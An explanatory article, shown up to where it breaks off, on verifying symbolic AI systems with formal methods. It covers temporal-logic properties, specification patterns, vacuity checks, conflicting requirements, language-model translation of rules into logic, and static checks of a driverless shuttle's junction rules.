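# Verifying symbolic AI with formal methods, model checking and scenario-based simulation

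## What symbolic AI is and what it means to verify it

Symbolic AI is artificial intelligence that represents knowledge as explicit symbols, rules or logical statements and reasons over them to draw conclusions or choose actions. *Learning to Play* (2026) traces its roots to mathematical logic. The program starts from facts and assumptions about the world and works out what follows from them. Connectionism, the other main tradition, is inspired by biology and includes today's neural networks. It builds behaviour out of many small connected elements.

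A symbolic system is built from statements that people can read, so engineers can check its reasoning logically with formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for specifying and checking software. They can also test the system in simulation, where it runs in an artificial version of its surroundings.

Most symbolic systems keep their knowledge base, the stored facts and rules, separate from the engine that draws conclusions from it. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) points out that this lets developers reuse the engine in another field. People can generally explain how a symbolic system reached a conclusion. The main kinds of symbolic system differ in what the knowledge base holds and what the engine does with it.

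- A rule base is a list of if-then rules. Early expert systems for medical diagnosis used rules of this sort to get from a patient's symptoms to a disease.
- A logic program states facts and conditional rules in a language such as Prolog and answers queries by deduction. Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025), in *Mind the Gaps*, put the junction rules of the UK Highway Code into this form, so that a simulated car can query whether it may enter.
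- An ontology defines the categories of a field and the relations between them: every ambulance is an emergency vehicle, and every emergency vehicle is a vehicle.
- A planner takes a starting situation, a goal and a description of the available actions, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. The planner aboard NASA's Deep Space One probe turned general mission goals into detailed activities.
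- A BDI agent chooses among ready-made plans using explicit beliefs, desires (its goals) and intentions (the goals it is currently pursuing). In an example from *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022), the event "potential-collision" triggers a plan, on condition that the agent holds the belief "pedestrian-ahead".

A BDI agent works in a loop, which *Testing BDI-based Multi-Agent Systems using Discrete Event Simulation* (Baiardi, Burattini and colleagues, 2026) divides into three phases. The agent senses by updating its beliefs from sensors and messages. It deliberates by picking one event, a plan for handling it and an intention to advance. It then acts by carrying out a single step of that intention. The loop matters for verification because it splits behaviour into separate steps that a program can follow one at a time.

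The legal definition of AI is slightly different. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), a non-binding interpretation of the EU's AI Act, count logic- and knowledge-based approaches as AI but exclude programs that only execute rules defined solely by people. A program with a few hand-written rules may therefore fall outside the Act, but the checks used to verify it are the same.

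### Rules and learned weights

Menzies and Pecheur (2004), in *Verification and Validation and Artificial Intelligence*, illustrate the advantage of explicit knowledge with a few lines of Prolog. The facts link measles to a temperature and spots, and gastro to a temperature and dehydration. A rule says there is evidence for a disease if one of its subtypes has a symptom that somebody has observed. A user can enter symptoms to get a diagnosis, but the same lines can also be used to find what could explain spots. With one more rule, they can be used to find that dehydration would distinguish gastro from measles. The existing knowledge doesn't have to be rewritten for each new question, and one such question is whether any permitted situation can lead to a forbidden conclusion.

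There is also less distance between the design and the program. In ordinary software a programmer may change the code and forget to update the design document, so that a proof about the design no longer covers what runs. In a model-based AI system, Menzies and Pecheur write, "the high-level description is the system": the engine executes the statements that a person reads. (The engine itself remains ordinary code, with room for ordinary bugs.)

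Explicit reasoning also leaves a record that can be used to explain a system's actions. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) describes a rover that patrols a nuclear waste store. On its way to waypoint B, the rover forms the belief that an obstacle blocks the route, drops the plan and heads for waypoint C. The stored belief and the plan it triggered are enough to explain the detour to an inspector.

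A neural network stores what it has learned as weights, numbers that training adjusts, and a single weight seldom corresponds to a rule that a person could read. Engineers can check such networks mathematically, and the tools have become good at it. In the 2026 round of an annual competition, the best tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, each time by proving the stated property or finding an input that violates it. Even so, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) calls neural network verification an open problem.

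The properties in that competition are mostly narrow. Many require that an image classifier keep its answer when the pixels of one given picture change very slightly. The largest network had 138 million parameters, a small fraction of the size of a current language model. Richer properties are possible when the inputs have plain meanings. For example, one set of problems concerns 45 small networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft based on five numbers describing the aircraft's state. But a prover cannot check that "the network recognises every pedestrian", because nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels.

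Explicit rules have drawbacks. Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, notes that somebody has to engineer the knowledge and that some problems are hard to express as rules. Luckcuck advises making the high-level decisions symbolic and using learned components only for tasks such as vision. Any proof about the decisions then assumes that the sensors and learned components report accurately, which is a large assumption that reasoning about the rules cannot test.

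### Verification and validation

Verification means checking that a system meets its stated requirements. Validation means checking that the system and its requirements meet people's actual needs. Luckcuck cites the software engineer Barry Boehm's informal version, in which verification answers the question "Am I building the product right?" and validation answers "Am I building the right product?"

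Renkhoff, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Verification and Validation, Testing and Evaluations*, relate verification and validation to the logical notions of validity and soundness. An argument is valid if its conclusion cannot be false when its premises are true, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. In their example, the premises are that all animals are birds and that all dogs are animals, and the conclusion is that all dogs are birds. A theorem prover would rightly accept this argument because it is valid, but it is unsound because the first premise is false.

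A vehicle can go wrong in the same way. Suppose it is required to move only when the road is clear, and its knowledge base contains the statement that a road is clear when the sensors report nothing on it. In thick fog that statement is false, and the vehicle can drive into an obstacle the sensors missed even if every deduction from the statement is valid. Verification against the knowledge base cannot reveal this fault because the false statement is one of the knowledge base's assumptions.

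The comparison with logic covers only part of validation, though. The nuclear-store rover must keep a specified distance from the drums. Even if it always does so and all its premises are true, the distance may be too short. Only someone who understands the drums and the radiation can judge whether it is.

How much of the verification a machine can do depends on the logic. Propositional logic joins statements that are true or false with words like "and", "or" and "not". A truth table can show whether any argument in this logic is valid, but the table doubles in length with each added statement. First-order logic adds "all" and "some", so it can express general claims about objects, but no procedure can tell, for every argument, whether it is valid. Renkhoff and colleagues describe a method that confirms any valid argument but may run for ever on an invalid one. Much of the skill in formal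 verification lies in stating a problem so that a machine can finish checking it.

### Consistency, completeness and correctness

A system is logically consistent if it never produces contradictory conclusions or commands in any permitted situation. It is complete if it has an answer or action for every permitted situation. (Logicians also use "complete" in a different sense, for a proof system that can derive every valid statement.) It is correct if its behaviour meets the stated requirements. A system can have any one of these qualities without the other two.

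One example is a greenhouse controller that reads the temperature as hot, mild or cold and can command a vent to open or close. Its only requirement is that when the temperature is hot, it commands "open" and nothing else.

| Rules | Consistent | Complete | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot: close | yes | no | no |
| any temperature: open; any temperature: close | no | yes | no |
| hot: open; mild: open; mild: close | no | no | yes |

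With the single rule "hot: close", the controller never issues conflicting commands, but it issues none in mild or cold weather and overheats the plants in hot weather. The pair of rules for any temperature always produces a command, but it also always produces the opposite command. The last set produces conflicting commands in mild weather and none in cold weather, yet it meets the requirement, because the requirement covers only hot weather. A check for correctness is only as thorough as its list of requirements. An engineer can close this loophole by adding a requirement that the controller issue exactly one command at every temperature, so that correctness includes the other two qualities.

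Contradictions and gaps in a rule base are not always faults, so a person has to look at each one. Menzies and Pecheur report a classification of such anomalies by Alun Preece, who stresses that an anomaly may be harmless.

### From testing to proof

Several of the methods describe behaviour as states and transitions. A state is a snapshot of everything the description covers at one moment, for instance "mild, vent open". A transition is a permitted step from one state to the next, such as the change to "hot, vent open" when the sun comes out. A property is a requirement written in logic so that a program can check it. Many properties concern the order of events and need temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "eventually". One property for the nuclear-store rover is that the agent eventually believes it has reached its goal.

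*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) represents a model as a structure M = (S, S₀, R, L). S is the set of states, and S₀ is the set of states in which a run may begin. R is the set of transitions, and L labels each state with the basic statements that are true in it. The expression M ⊨ φ means that the model M satisfies the property φ.

Menzies and Pecheur arrange the methods of verification in a spectrum, on which stronger verdicts generally demand more expertise.

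| Method | What it needs | What a clean result establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | A system that runs, with inputs and expected outputs | These particular runs came out right |
| Run-time monitoring | A running system or its logs, and properties to compare them with | The observed runs met the properties |
| Static analysis | The source code or rules, and patience with false alarms | The code is free of certain kinds of error |
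| Model checking | A finite model small enough to search, and properties | The properties hold in every reachable state of the model |
| Theorem proving | A description in logic and, often, a skilled user | The properties hold in every case the description covers, even infinitely many |

The spectrum is a general tendency with exceptions. A comparative experiment at NASA found that using static analysis well can require a deep understanding of the tool's algorithms, even though the method looks automatic. In 2004 Menzies and Pecheur described theorem proving as confined mostly to academic studies, but by 2021 Luckcuck could cite a proof that a ground rover avoids collisions with moving obstacles, in which the prover carried out 85 per cent of the steps automatically.

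The Deep Space One probe illustrates the differences in practice. NASA spent a year testing its Remote Agent, the AI software meant to run the probe without ground control. When the software first took control in flight, in 1999, it deadlocked, meaning that parts of the program were waiting for one another and none could proceed. The cause was an unlikely coincidence in the timing of two processes, one that testing had never produced. Two years earlier, a NASA team had applied the model checker Spin to parts of the same software and found five bugs in how its processes interact, including one of exactly the same kind as the bug that later caused the deadlock.

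The stronger method could therefore find what a year of tests had missed, but it did not prevent the freeze because the faulty code was in a part that the team had not modelled. The checking took less than a week, but building the model by hand took about a month and a half of work. Some newer tools avoid part of this modelling work. *Safe-ROS* (2025) contrasts traditional checking of an abstract model with model checking of programs, which follows the execution paths of the code itself.

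Monitoring supports weaker claims but scales better. K9, an experimental planetary rover, had a controller of 35,000 lines of code. A monitor checked each run against properties derived from the rover's plan. The monitor exposed a flaw in how the controller interpreted plans, and the same flaw occurred in field tests before the developers fixed it.

The strength of a result also depends on whether it comes from a model or the real system. A model checker covers every reachable state of a model, but the model may leave out real conditions, such as ice on the road. A test drive on real ice includes that condition but covers only one run. Luckcuck calls the difference between design-time models and the world the reality gap, and recommends monitoring the system in operation as one way to bridge it.

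### A shuttle at a junction

One small example can carry all of these ideas. A driverless shuttle approaches a road junction. Its decision-maker receives three yes/no inputs: whether the light is red, whether a police officer is waving the shuttle on, and whether a person is ahead. It can choose between two actions, go and stop. Its knowledge base holds three rules:

- R1: red: stop.
- R2: officer waves: go.
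- R3: person ahead: stop.

The rules have no order of priority. Whenever the condition of a rule is true, the rule issues its command.

The shuttle resembles the system that Sartor and colleagues built, but is much simpler. Their cars query Prolog rules in a simulated network of three roads and two junctions. The rules include the Highway Code's instruction to stop at a "Stop" sign and wait for a safe gap in the traffic. Phrases like "safe gap" and "take extra care" cause much of the difficulty, because a human driver can interpret them but a program needs something more definite. The shuttle avoids this problem because its inputs are plainly true or false. Sartor and colleagues also assume that the sensor readings are correct, and the same assumption applies to the shuttle.

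To verify such a system, people first state its requirements precisely enough for a machine to test. Static checks come next because they take little effort and need only the rules, which they search for contradictions and gaps without running anything. Model checking then searches the states that the shuttle and its surroundings can reach together, and simulated scenarios place the same decision-maker among moving vehicles and people. Where the two kinds of result disagree, comparing them shows whether the model, the simulation or the shuttle is at fault. Finally, people judge whether the evidence is enough to let the shuttle drive.

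## Writing requirements as properties a machine can check

A requirement written in English usually leaves some details unspecified. For example, "The shuttle must stop for people" does not specify how soon the shuttle must stop, or whether it may ever move again. A formal property has exactly one meaning, so much of the work of writing one is deciding what the English sentence was supposed to mean.

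### Temporal logic

Most of the properties in this section use linear temporal logic (LTL). An LTL formula is true or false of a run, which is an endless sequence of states, one per step. The usual connectives (¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or", → for "if ... then") combine statements about a single state. The temporal operators link one state to later ones.

| Operator | Read as | True at a given step if |
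|---|---|---|
| X p | next p | p is true at the following step |
| G p | always p | p is true at this step and every later one |
| F p | eventually p | p is true at this step or some later one |
| p U q | p until q | q is true now or later, and p is true at every step before that |
| p W q | p weak until q | p U q is true, or p stays true for ever |

Many papers write □ for G and ◇ for F. The operators can be nested. For example, G F p means that at every step, p is true then or at some later step, so p is true infinitely often. The formula p → q ("if p then q") is false only when p is true and q is false, so it is true whenever p is false. Several of the mistakes described below come from the case where p is false.

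A safety property states that something bad never happens, and a liveness property states that something good eventually happens. A finite part of a run is enough to violate a safety property, because nothing that happens after the shuttle hits someone can undo the collision. It is never enough to violate a liveness property, because a shuttle that has stood still for an hour might still move a minute later. A model checker can refute the claim that the shuttle eventually moves by finding a loop of states that the shuttle could repeat forever without moving. A tester, who can only observe finite runs, has to add a deadline, which turns the requirement into a safety property.

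### Property patterns

Formulas soon become hard to read. Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett (1999), in *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification*, give the example of a lift that may arrive at a floor at most twice between the call from that floor and the opening of its doors there. In LTL this takes five "untils", each inside the last. They proposed that engineers should start from a small catalogue of patterns instead. Each pattern is a common kind of requirement with a ready-made formula, in which the engineer only fills in the blanks. These are the simplest ones, in LTL:

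| Pattern | Requirement | Formula for a whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Absence | P never happens | G ¬P |
| Universality | P is true throughout | G P |
| Existence | P happens at some point | F P |
| Response | whenever P happens, S follows | G (P → F S) |
| Precedence | P does not happen before S has | ¬P W S |

The catalogue also has a pattern for events that happen a limited number of times, such as the lift's arrivals, and patterns for chains of events. Each pattern has a scope, the part of the run in which it applies. The scope may be the whole run, the part before or after some event, or the part between two events. For example, "The shuttle does not reverse between entering the junction and leaving it" is an absence pattern with a "between" scope. A fifth scope, "after Q until R", differs from "between Q and R" in that it still applies if R never comes. Specification Patterns' online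 table of formulas, *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, uses the weak until in some formulas because it often makes them easier to understand.

Dwyer and colleagues tested the catalogue against 555 properties from at least 35 sources, including published papers, other researchers and their own students. They matched 511 (92 per cent) to a pattern. Response, universality and absence alone accounted for about 80 per cent. They also found about ten formulas that were clearly wrong, because they either made no sense or did not match their prose descriptions. Their only evidence on whether the patterns lead people to write fewer wrong formulas was anecdotes from teaching. Menzies and Pecheur nevertheless recommend the patterns for AI software, because writing properties directly in temporal logic may take doctoral-level mathematical skill, which is scarce.

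### From a sentence to a formula

To formalize the requirement "The shuttle must stop for people," the engineer first chooses a vocabulary of basic statements. Two are enough here. The statement *person* means that the sensor reports a person ahead, and *moving* means that the wheels are turning. "Stopped" is written as ¬*moving*. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, recommend that each basic statement describe one thing and be phrased positively. If "moving" and "stopped" had separate symbols, a model could make both true at once. The vocabulary also includes a timing convention: in each step the shuttle reads its inputs and chooses a command, which takes effect in the next step.

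The next step is to choose a pattern. "Stop for people" sounds like a response, but the plain response formula G (person → F ¬moving) sets no deadline, so a shuttle that hit the person and stopped a minute later would satisfy it. In their survey, Dwyer and colleagues found eight properties that required the response in the next state, and the shuttle needs this variant. The following list contains this requirement and two others.

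- P1, never moving with a person ahead: G ¬(person ∧ moving)
- P2, stopped one step after a person is seen: G (person → X ¬moving)
- P3, moving again and again, provided the way is open again and again: G F open → G F moving

Here *open* means that the light is not red and nobody is ahead. P3 is needed because a shuttle that never leaves its parking place satisfies both P1 and P2. P3 has a condition because somebody might stand in front of the shuttle forever, and waiting for them shouldn't count as a violation.

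The engineer writes each formula's assumptions beside it. P2 assumes that the shuttle can stop within one step. Stopping from 5 metres per second in a half-second step takes a deceleration of 10 metres per second squared, roughly the limit of tyres on a dry road, so either the step must be longer or the property must allow more steps. P1 needs the much stronger assumption that nobody ever steps out in front of a moving shuttle, because that would break P1 immediately, whatever the shuttle did next. With this assumption, P1 follows from P2 if the shuttle starts at rest. At any step with a person ahead, either the person was already there one step earlier, so P2 guarantees that the shuttle has stopped, or the person has only just arrived, so the assumption guarantees that the shuttle was standing still.

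Finally, the engineer tries the formulas on a few behaviours whose verdicts are easy to work out by hand.

| Behaviour | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The way stays open and the shuttle keeps moving | true | true | true |
| A person steps out in front of the moving shuttle, which is at rest one step later; the person leaves, the way stays open and the shuttle drives on | false | true | true |
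| The same, but the shuttle takes two steps to stop | false | false | true |
| The way stays open and the shuttle never moves | true | true | false |
| A person stands in front of the stationary shuttle for ever | true | true | true |

If any entry surprises the people who asked for the requirement, the formula doesn't yet match their intention. The second row is the most useful here. Many people would say this shuttle behaved well, and if they do, P2 is closer to what they want than P1.

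### Translating the Rules of the Air

Real regulations call for many more such choices. *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation* (Webster, Cameron and colleagues, 2014) translates part of the UK Rules of the Air into formulas for a simulated unmanned aircraft. A BDI agent called the Executive makes the aircraft's high-level decisions. It receives sensor reports and requests routes from a separate planner. The formulas are written in LTL extended with an operator B, where B p means that the agent believes p. This limits each property to what the agent could know. If a sensor misses an approaching aircraft, the agent never forms the belief that it is there, so a requirement to act on that belief is still satisfied.

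Three of the rules concern collisions. Two aircraft that approach head-on with a danger of collision must each turn right. Clearance from air traffic control does not relieve the commander of the duty to take "all possible measures" against a collision. And no aircraft may fly so close to another that it creates a danger of collision. Webster and colleagues gave all three the same translation:

G (B intruder → F B emergency-avoid)

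In words, whenever the Executive believes that an intruder aircraft is on a collision course, it will eventually believe that it has switched the aircraft to its emergency avoidance phase. The formula has no term for turning right, for distance or for a collision. Webster and colleagues justify the formula by the design of this aircraft. They assume that the sensor detects every intruder and informs the Executive, that the planner produces a route to the right and around the intruder, and that the flight control system follows that route. The Executive has no other means of avoiding a collision, so switching phase counts as taking all possible measures. The same formula would be too weak for an aircraft whose agent could also radio the other pilot.

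A proof of this property therefore establishes only that the Executive never fails to hand the problem over, and the other steps need separate evidence. The formula also requires the phase switch only "eventually", so an agent that switched a minute too late would still satisfy it.

The ban on taxiing without permission became three formulas, one each for taxiing, lining up and taking off. Each requires that whenever the agent believes it is in that phase, it also believes it has clearance for that phase. A duty to pay attention to air traffic control became G F B polled, meaning that the agent keeps polling its radio subsystem for news. This translation assumes that the subsystem passes on any new instruction when polled.

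The rule against flying within 500 feet of a person, vessel, vehicle or structure changed more. The translation leaves out the exception for written permission, which makes it stricter than the rule. It also replaces the distance with an alert from the sensor, and the prohibition with a response: after an alert in flight, the agent eventually switches to emergency avoidance. (Webster and colleagues separately checked the distance itself, with a more detailed model of the surroundings.)

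One translation appears to be stricter than the original rule. The rule forbids an aircraft to set off if it cannot reach its destination's control tower by radio and the forecast there is bad enough. The formula requires that if these conditions hold while the aircraft is waiting at the ramp, it stays there *always*. An aircraft that waited for the weather to clear and then took off would obey the rule but violate the formula. "Stays at the ramp" W "the conditions have passed" would be closer to the English.

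### Requirements that conflict

Webster and colleagues warn that the Rules of the Air need not be complete, accurate or even consistent with one another. Conflicts between requirements can be hard to see because each one looks sensible alone. Suppose the shuttle's owners add two more, "stop at red" and "obey the officer":

- G (red → X ¬moving)
- G (officer → X moving)

A set of requirements is satisfiable if at least one run makes all of them true. These two are satisfiable, because in some runs the officer waves only when the light is green. But the shuttle controls neither the light nor the officer's gestures, and if the officer waves while the light is red, the shuttle must be both stopped and moving at the next step.

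Requirements are satisfiable if some combination of inputs and actions meets them all. Realisability is stricter because it requires that the shuttle, seeing only the inputs so far, can always choose actions that keep every requirement true, whatever its surroundings do next. "Stop at red" and "obey the officer" are not realisable together, because no strategy can satisfy both when an officer waves the shuttle through a red light.

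P1 and P3 conflict in a less obvious way. If the way stays open as long as the shuttle stands still, but a person steps in front of it whenever it moves, the shuttle violates P3 by never moving and P1 by ever moving. We can remove the conflict by assuming that nobody steps out in front of a moving shuttle, or by dropping P1 and keeping P2.

Giving the officer priority over the light is better than assuming that the two never disagree, since officers direct traffic precisely when the lights should not be followed. The shuttle then stops at red *unless the officer is waving it on*. The officer's requirement also needs its own exception, for a person ahead. Some tools can search for such conflicts. Newcomb and Ochoa mention FRET, which accepts requirements in restricted English, translates them into temporal logic and passes them to other programs that check whether they are realisable.

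*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* describes the same kind of conflict in an airline's refund policy. One sentence rules out a refund for anyone who did not travel on a flight that operated, but a later section grants one to passengers who were denied boarding. The rules are satisfiable as a whole, but no answer satisfies both when a passenger is denied boarding and the flight then departs. The system's own rules can contradict each other in a similar way, and the same logic can detect those contradictions.

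### Vacuity, missing assumptions and mistranslation

A property is vacuously true when its condition never arises, so the rest of the formula is never tested. P2, for example, is true of any model in which no person ever appears, even if people were left out by mistake. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) gives the standard example that every request receives an acknowledgement, which is true of any system that never produces a request. Scopes create the same risk. If the shuttle never enters the junction, every property about what happens between entry and exit is true.

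To check for vacuity, an engineer replaces part of the formula with "true" or "false", whichever makes the formula harder to satisfy, and runs the model checker again. In P2, the engineer replaces X ¬moving with "false". The result, G (person → false), is true only if no person ever appears. If this stricter formula also passes, P2 passed vacuously. The check takes one extra run for a part that occurs only once in the formula. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), Beer and colleagues published an efficient method in 2001, and vacuity checking has since become a standard step in commercial model checkers. A vacuous result isn't always a fault, and is expected on a track closed to pedestrians.

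A missing assumption usually shows up as a failure that seems unfair. If an engineer writes P3 without its condition, as G F moving, the model checker returns a counterexample in which somebody blocks the shuttle for ever. The engineer then has to decide whether the surroundings can behave like that and, if so, whether the shuttle should be excused. Any added assumption must be satisfied by some run of the model, because a property that depends on an impossible assumption is vacuously true. It must also be true in the world, which no model checker can establish. The assumption that nobody steps out in front of a moving shuttle may hold on a fenced track but is false on most streets, where a proof of P1 that relies on it gives little assurance.

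*Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) gives a rule for which way it is safer to err when writing a formula. A formula that a system must satisfy should be at least as strong as the intended requirement, because a weaker one will let violations through. A formula that the proof assumes should claim no more than the system's surroundings actually deliver.

Mistranslation is harder to spot because a wrong formula may still be well formed. One requirement in Newcomb and Ochoa's study allows manual override except under two special conditions. Several language models wrote, in effect, "if automatic mode is on and neither condition is active, override is permitted at the next step". When either condition is active, the "if" part is false, so the whole formula is true even if override is permitted when it should be forbidden. An engineer can catch this error by writing down a behaviour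 that breaks the English requirement, such as permitting override during one of the conditions, and checking that the formula is false for it. Behaviours that obey the requirement would not expose the error.

Translators can also silently repair a false statement. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe a model translating the deliberately false statement "if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51" (the correct value is 45). The model declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the condition is impossible and the false claim becomes provable. The example comes from *FaithformBench* (2026), a collection of 12,784 steps of mathematical reasoning and altered versions of them. It found high rates of such "silent correction" in all the models specially trained for translation, and much lower rates in general-purpose models.

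### Translation by language models

Writing formulas by hand is slow, so many teams now ask language models for a first draft. In 2025 these drafts were often wrong. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) tested GPT-4o on 112 requirements from two real aerospace systems, without worked examples, and only 49 of the resulting LTL formulas had the right meaning. In one case the model treated "unless" as just a negation, when the requirement meant that one behaviour should continue until certain conditions occurred.

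Newcomb and Ochoa tested six newer models on 15 requirements from seven software documents. Each model saw two worked examples and translated each requirement into a formula five times. The researchers judged all 450 formulas by hand. The share of correct first attempts ranged from 63 per cent for GPT-5 mini to 83 per cent for GPT-5.2. The wrong formulas most often left out part of the requirement (32 cases) or defined a basic statement badly (29). In 23 cases the formula could be true while the requirement was being broken, which is the most dangerous error because a checker would report success.

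Long requirements were not always the hardest. All six models always succeeded on a complicated rule for retrying a failed connection, which had a clear "until" structure. They averaged only 17 per cent on the manual override and 27 per cent on a short rule that only the person who started a call may talk while the others listen. Traffic rules also often contain permissions and exceptions, so these weaknesses matter for a system like the shuttle. However, fifteen requirements is a small sample, and the leading models in late 2026 are newer than any in the study and may well make fewer mistakes.

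*NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) improved training by rewarding a model when a symbolic checker approved its formulas. This raised the share of formulas equivalent to the reference by more than 30 per cent compared with training on examples alone. But someone still has to check whether a particular formula is right, usually without a correct version to compare it with.

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) describes a way to check a model's translation of a rule into logic. A model translates the logic back into English, then translates that English into logic again. A solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be true together, tests whether the first and last formulas are equivalent. If they differ, the meaning changed during at least one step, and a model tries to find and repair the faulty step. In tests on 150 Texas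 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules, those that failed the solver's test showed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much drift in meaning, as measured by a separate language model, as those that passed. Amrollahi and colleagues stress that equivalence is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful translation, because the process can reproduce the same misreading consistently.

Taking a vote among several translations has a similar weakness. Acar and Goldweber had a model produce multiple formulas for each of 64 safety properties of Amazon's cloud services. For 44 properties, all the formulas were equivalent. For the other 20, an expert determined the right answer by deploying configurations that obeyed or broke each property, and the most popular formula turned out to be too weak in 5 cases. One property was that all methods in a certain kind of service have logging enabled. The most popular formula required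 logging only if there were any methods, so a service with no methods would pass vacuously. The intended reading also required at least one method.

Acar and Goldweber instead order the candidates by logical strength. Starting from the strongest, their program moves to a weaker formula only if a language model judges that the additional situations it allows still satisfy the English sentence. In the 20 cases, the program matched the expert in 18, was stricter than necessary in 2, and never made an unsafe choice. When the same model judged each candidate formula as a whole, it accepted an unsafe one in 5 cases and rejected every candidate in another 6, so the improvement evidently came from asking smaller questions. In a further 152 cases, the researchers inspected only the suspicious choices and confirmed that 3 were too weak.

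Amazon already sells a service of this kind, Automated Reasoning checks, which tests whether a chatbot's answers follow from a company's written policy. As An and colleagues describe it, a language model splits the policy into passages and translates each into variables and logical rules, which people can then review. When the chatbot answers a customer, three models separately translate the answer, and the solver compares their versions. The service marks an answer valid only if all three translations agree and the claim follows from the rules. Otherwise it explains the problem, for example by giving one situation where the answer would be right and another where it would be wrong.

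The researchers tested the service on 563 questions with answers, running each three times, using rules that no person had reviewed. They report "soundness" of 99.4 per cent, meaning that 10 of the 1,689 decisions wrongly approved an answer. This measure favours cautious systems, since one that never approved anything would score 100 per cent. The service approved only 179 answers, so about one approval in 18 was wrong. It approved only 14.9 per cent of the valid answers. With a single translation instead of three, it approved 28 per cent of them, but wrong approvals rose from 10 to 27. Missing more valid answers to reduce wrong approvals may suit a business that can pass doubtful answers to staff.

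In a small trial on the airline's refund policy, with 62 test cases, human review cut wrong approvals from two to none and raised the share of valid answers that the service recognised from 25 to 45.5 per cent. The review took several hours, partly spent on questions that the text does not settle, such as whether passengers whose flight leaves five hours late can claim a refund if they travel on it anyway.

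## Checking rules for contradictions and gaps

In the 1980s and 1990s, researchers developed many of the static checks for contradictions and gaps to test expert systems, which are programs that apply a specialist's rules to tasks such as diagnosis. The same checks work on a vehicle's rules or an airline's refund policy.

### Four classes of anomaly

*Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems* (Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh, 1992) sets out in first-order logic the classification of anomalies that Menzies and Pecheur report. There are four classes, and two rules are enough to illustrate each.

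| Class | Two rules | Why a checker flags them |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | professor and tenured: faculty member; professor: faculty member | Deleting the longer rule changes no conclusion |
| Conflict | teaching assistant: staff; teaching assistant and enrolled: student | An enrolled teaching assistant is both, and experts have declared that nobody can be both |
| Circularity | has a degree: graduate; graduate: has a degree | Each conclusion depends on the other |
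| Missing rule | has a degree: admit; no degree and failed the entrance test: reject | An applicant who has no degree but passed the test gets no answer |

Redundancy among rules can be a sign of a serious mistake. *Rule Subsumption* gives an example from SACON, an expert system for analysing structures. Under one correct rule, metal fatigue matters if the stress exceeds a certain level and the load repeats more than 10,000 times. The knowledge base also contained a version without the condition on repetition. This broader version made the correct rule redundant, along with two related rules for higher stresses and fewer repetitions. Deleting the three redundant rules would have left only the incorrect one.

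Circular rules can be harmless. In the table's example, the loop causes no problem if the user can enter either fact directly and the engine detects the loop. If the user can enter neither fact, neither rule can ever fire.

To find conflicts, a checker needs some knowledge that the rules don't contain. It can detect that "go" and "not go" are incompatible from their form, but someone has to declare that nobody is both staff and student. Experts also list the combinations of inputs that cannot occur, and the checker treats every other combination as permitted. Preece and colleagues note that experts can add to this list during checking if the first results include impossible cases. But a false entry can hide a real conflict. If the shuttle's engineers declared that officers never wave vehicles through a red light, the checker would report fewer conflicts, but the shuttle would still receive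 contradictory commands when an officer waved it through one.

### The junction rules in all eight situations

The shuttle has three yes/no inputs, so an engineer can check all eight possible situations by hand. Its rules are R1 (stop if the light is red), R2 (go if an officer waves) and R3 (stop if a person is ahead).

| Red | Officer waves | Person ahead | Commands from R1–R3 | Verdict | Command after repair |
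|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | none | gap | go |
| yes | no | no | stop | sound | stop |
| no | yes | no | go | sound | go |
| no | no | yes | stop | sound | stop |
| yes | yes | no | stop, go | conflict | go |
| yes | no | yes | stop | sound | stop |
| no | yes | yes | stop, go | conflict | stop |
| yes | yes | yes | stop, go | conflict | stop |

Three situations produce contradictory commands, one produces no command, and four are sound. The one without a command is the most ordinary situation, an open road with a green light, which nobody thought to write a rule for.

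The repair gives the rules an order of priority and adds a default:

1. Person ahead: stop.
2. Otherwise, officer waves: go.
3. Otherwise, red: stop.
4. Otherwise: go.

Each situation now produces exactly one command, and the four situations that were already sound keep the command they had. The order was a human decision. Ranking the light above the officer would have made the rules just as consistent, but the shuttle would have ignored officers at red lights.

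The default also needs thought, because it closes every gap, including those nobody has considered. If the engineers later add an input for an ambulance siren but forget to write a rule for it, the completeness check will still pass and the shuttle will drive on. The shuttle already goes at a broken traffic light when nobody is around, because a dark light isn't red. This problem isn't visible in the eight rows, because the inputs are the same for a dark light and a green one. A safer design would add an input for a green light, write an explicit rule for going on green, and make "stop" the default.

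### Asking a solver the right question

An engineer might instead give the three original rules to a solver and ask whether they are satisfiable. With "stop" written as ¬go, the rules become:

- red → ¬go
- officer → go
- person → ¬go

The solver would report them as satisfiable. When the light is green, with no officer waving and nobody ahead, all three conditions are false, so all three formulas are true. Most sets of if-then rules pass this test for the same reason, however badly they conflict when their conditions are true.

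Together, the first two formulas also imply ¬(red ∧ officer), meaning that no officer ever waves when the light is red. The rules were supposed to govern the shuttle, but in this form they also restrict what police officers can do. The solver can choose the inputs as well as the command, so it picks inputs for which the rules don't conflict.

The right question is whether there is a permitted input for which both commands follow from the rules. (This is like asking whether requirements are realisable, but for a single step.) To ask it, the engineer keeps "go" and "stop" as separate statements and makes each one true exactly when some rule issues that command:

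- go ↔ officer
- stop ↔ (red ∨ person)

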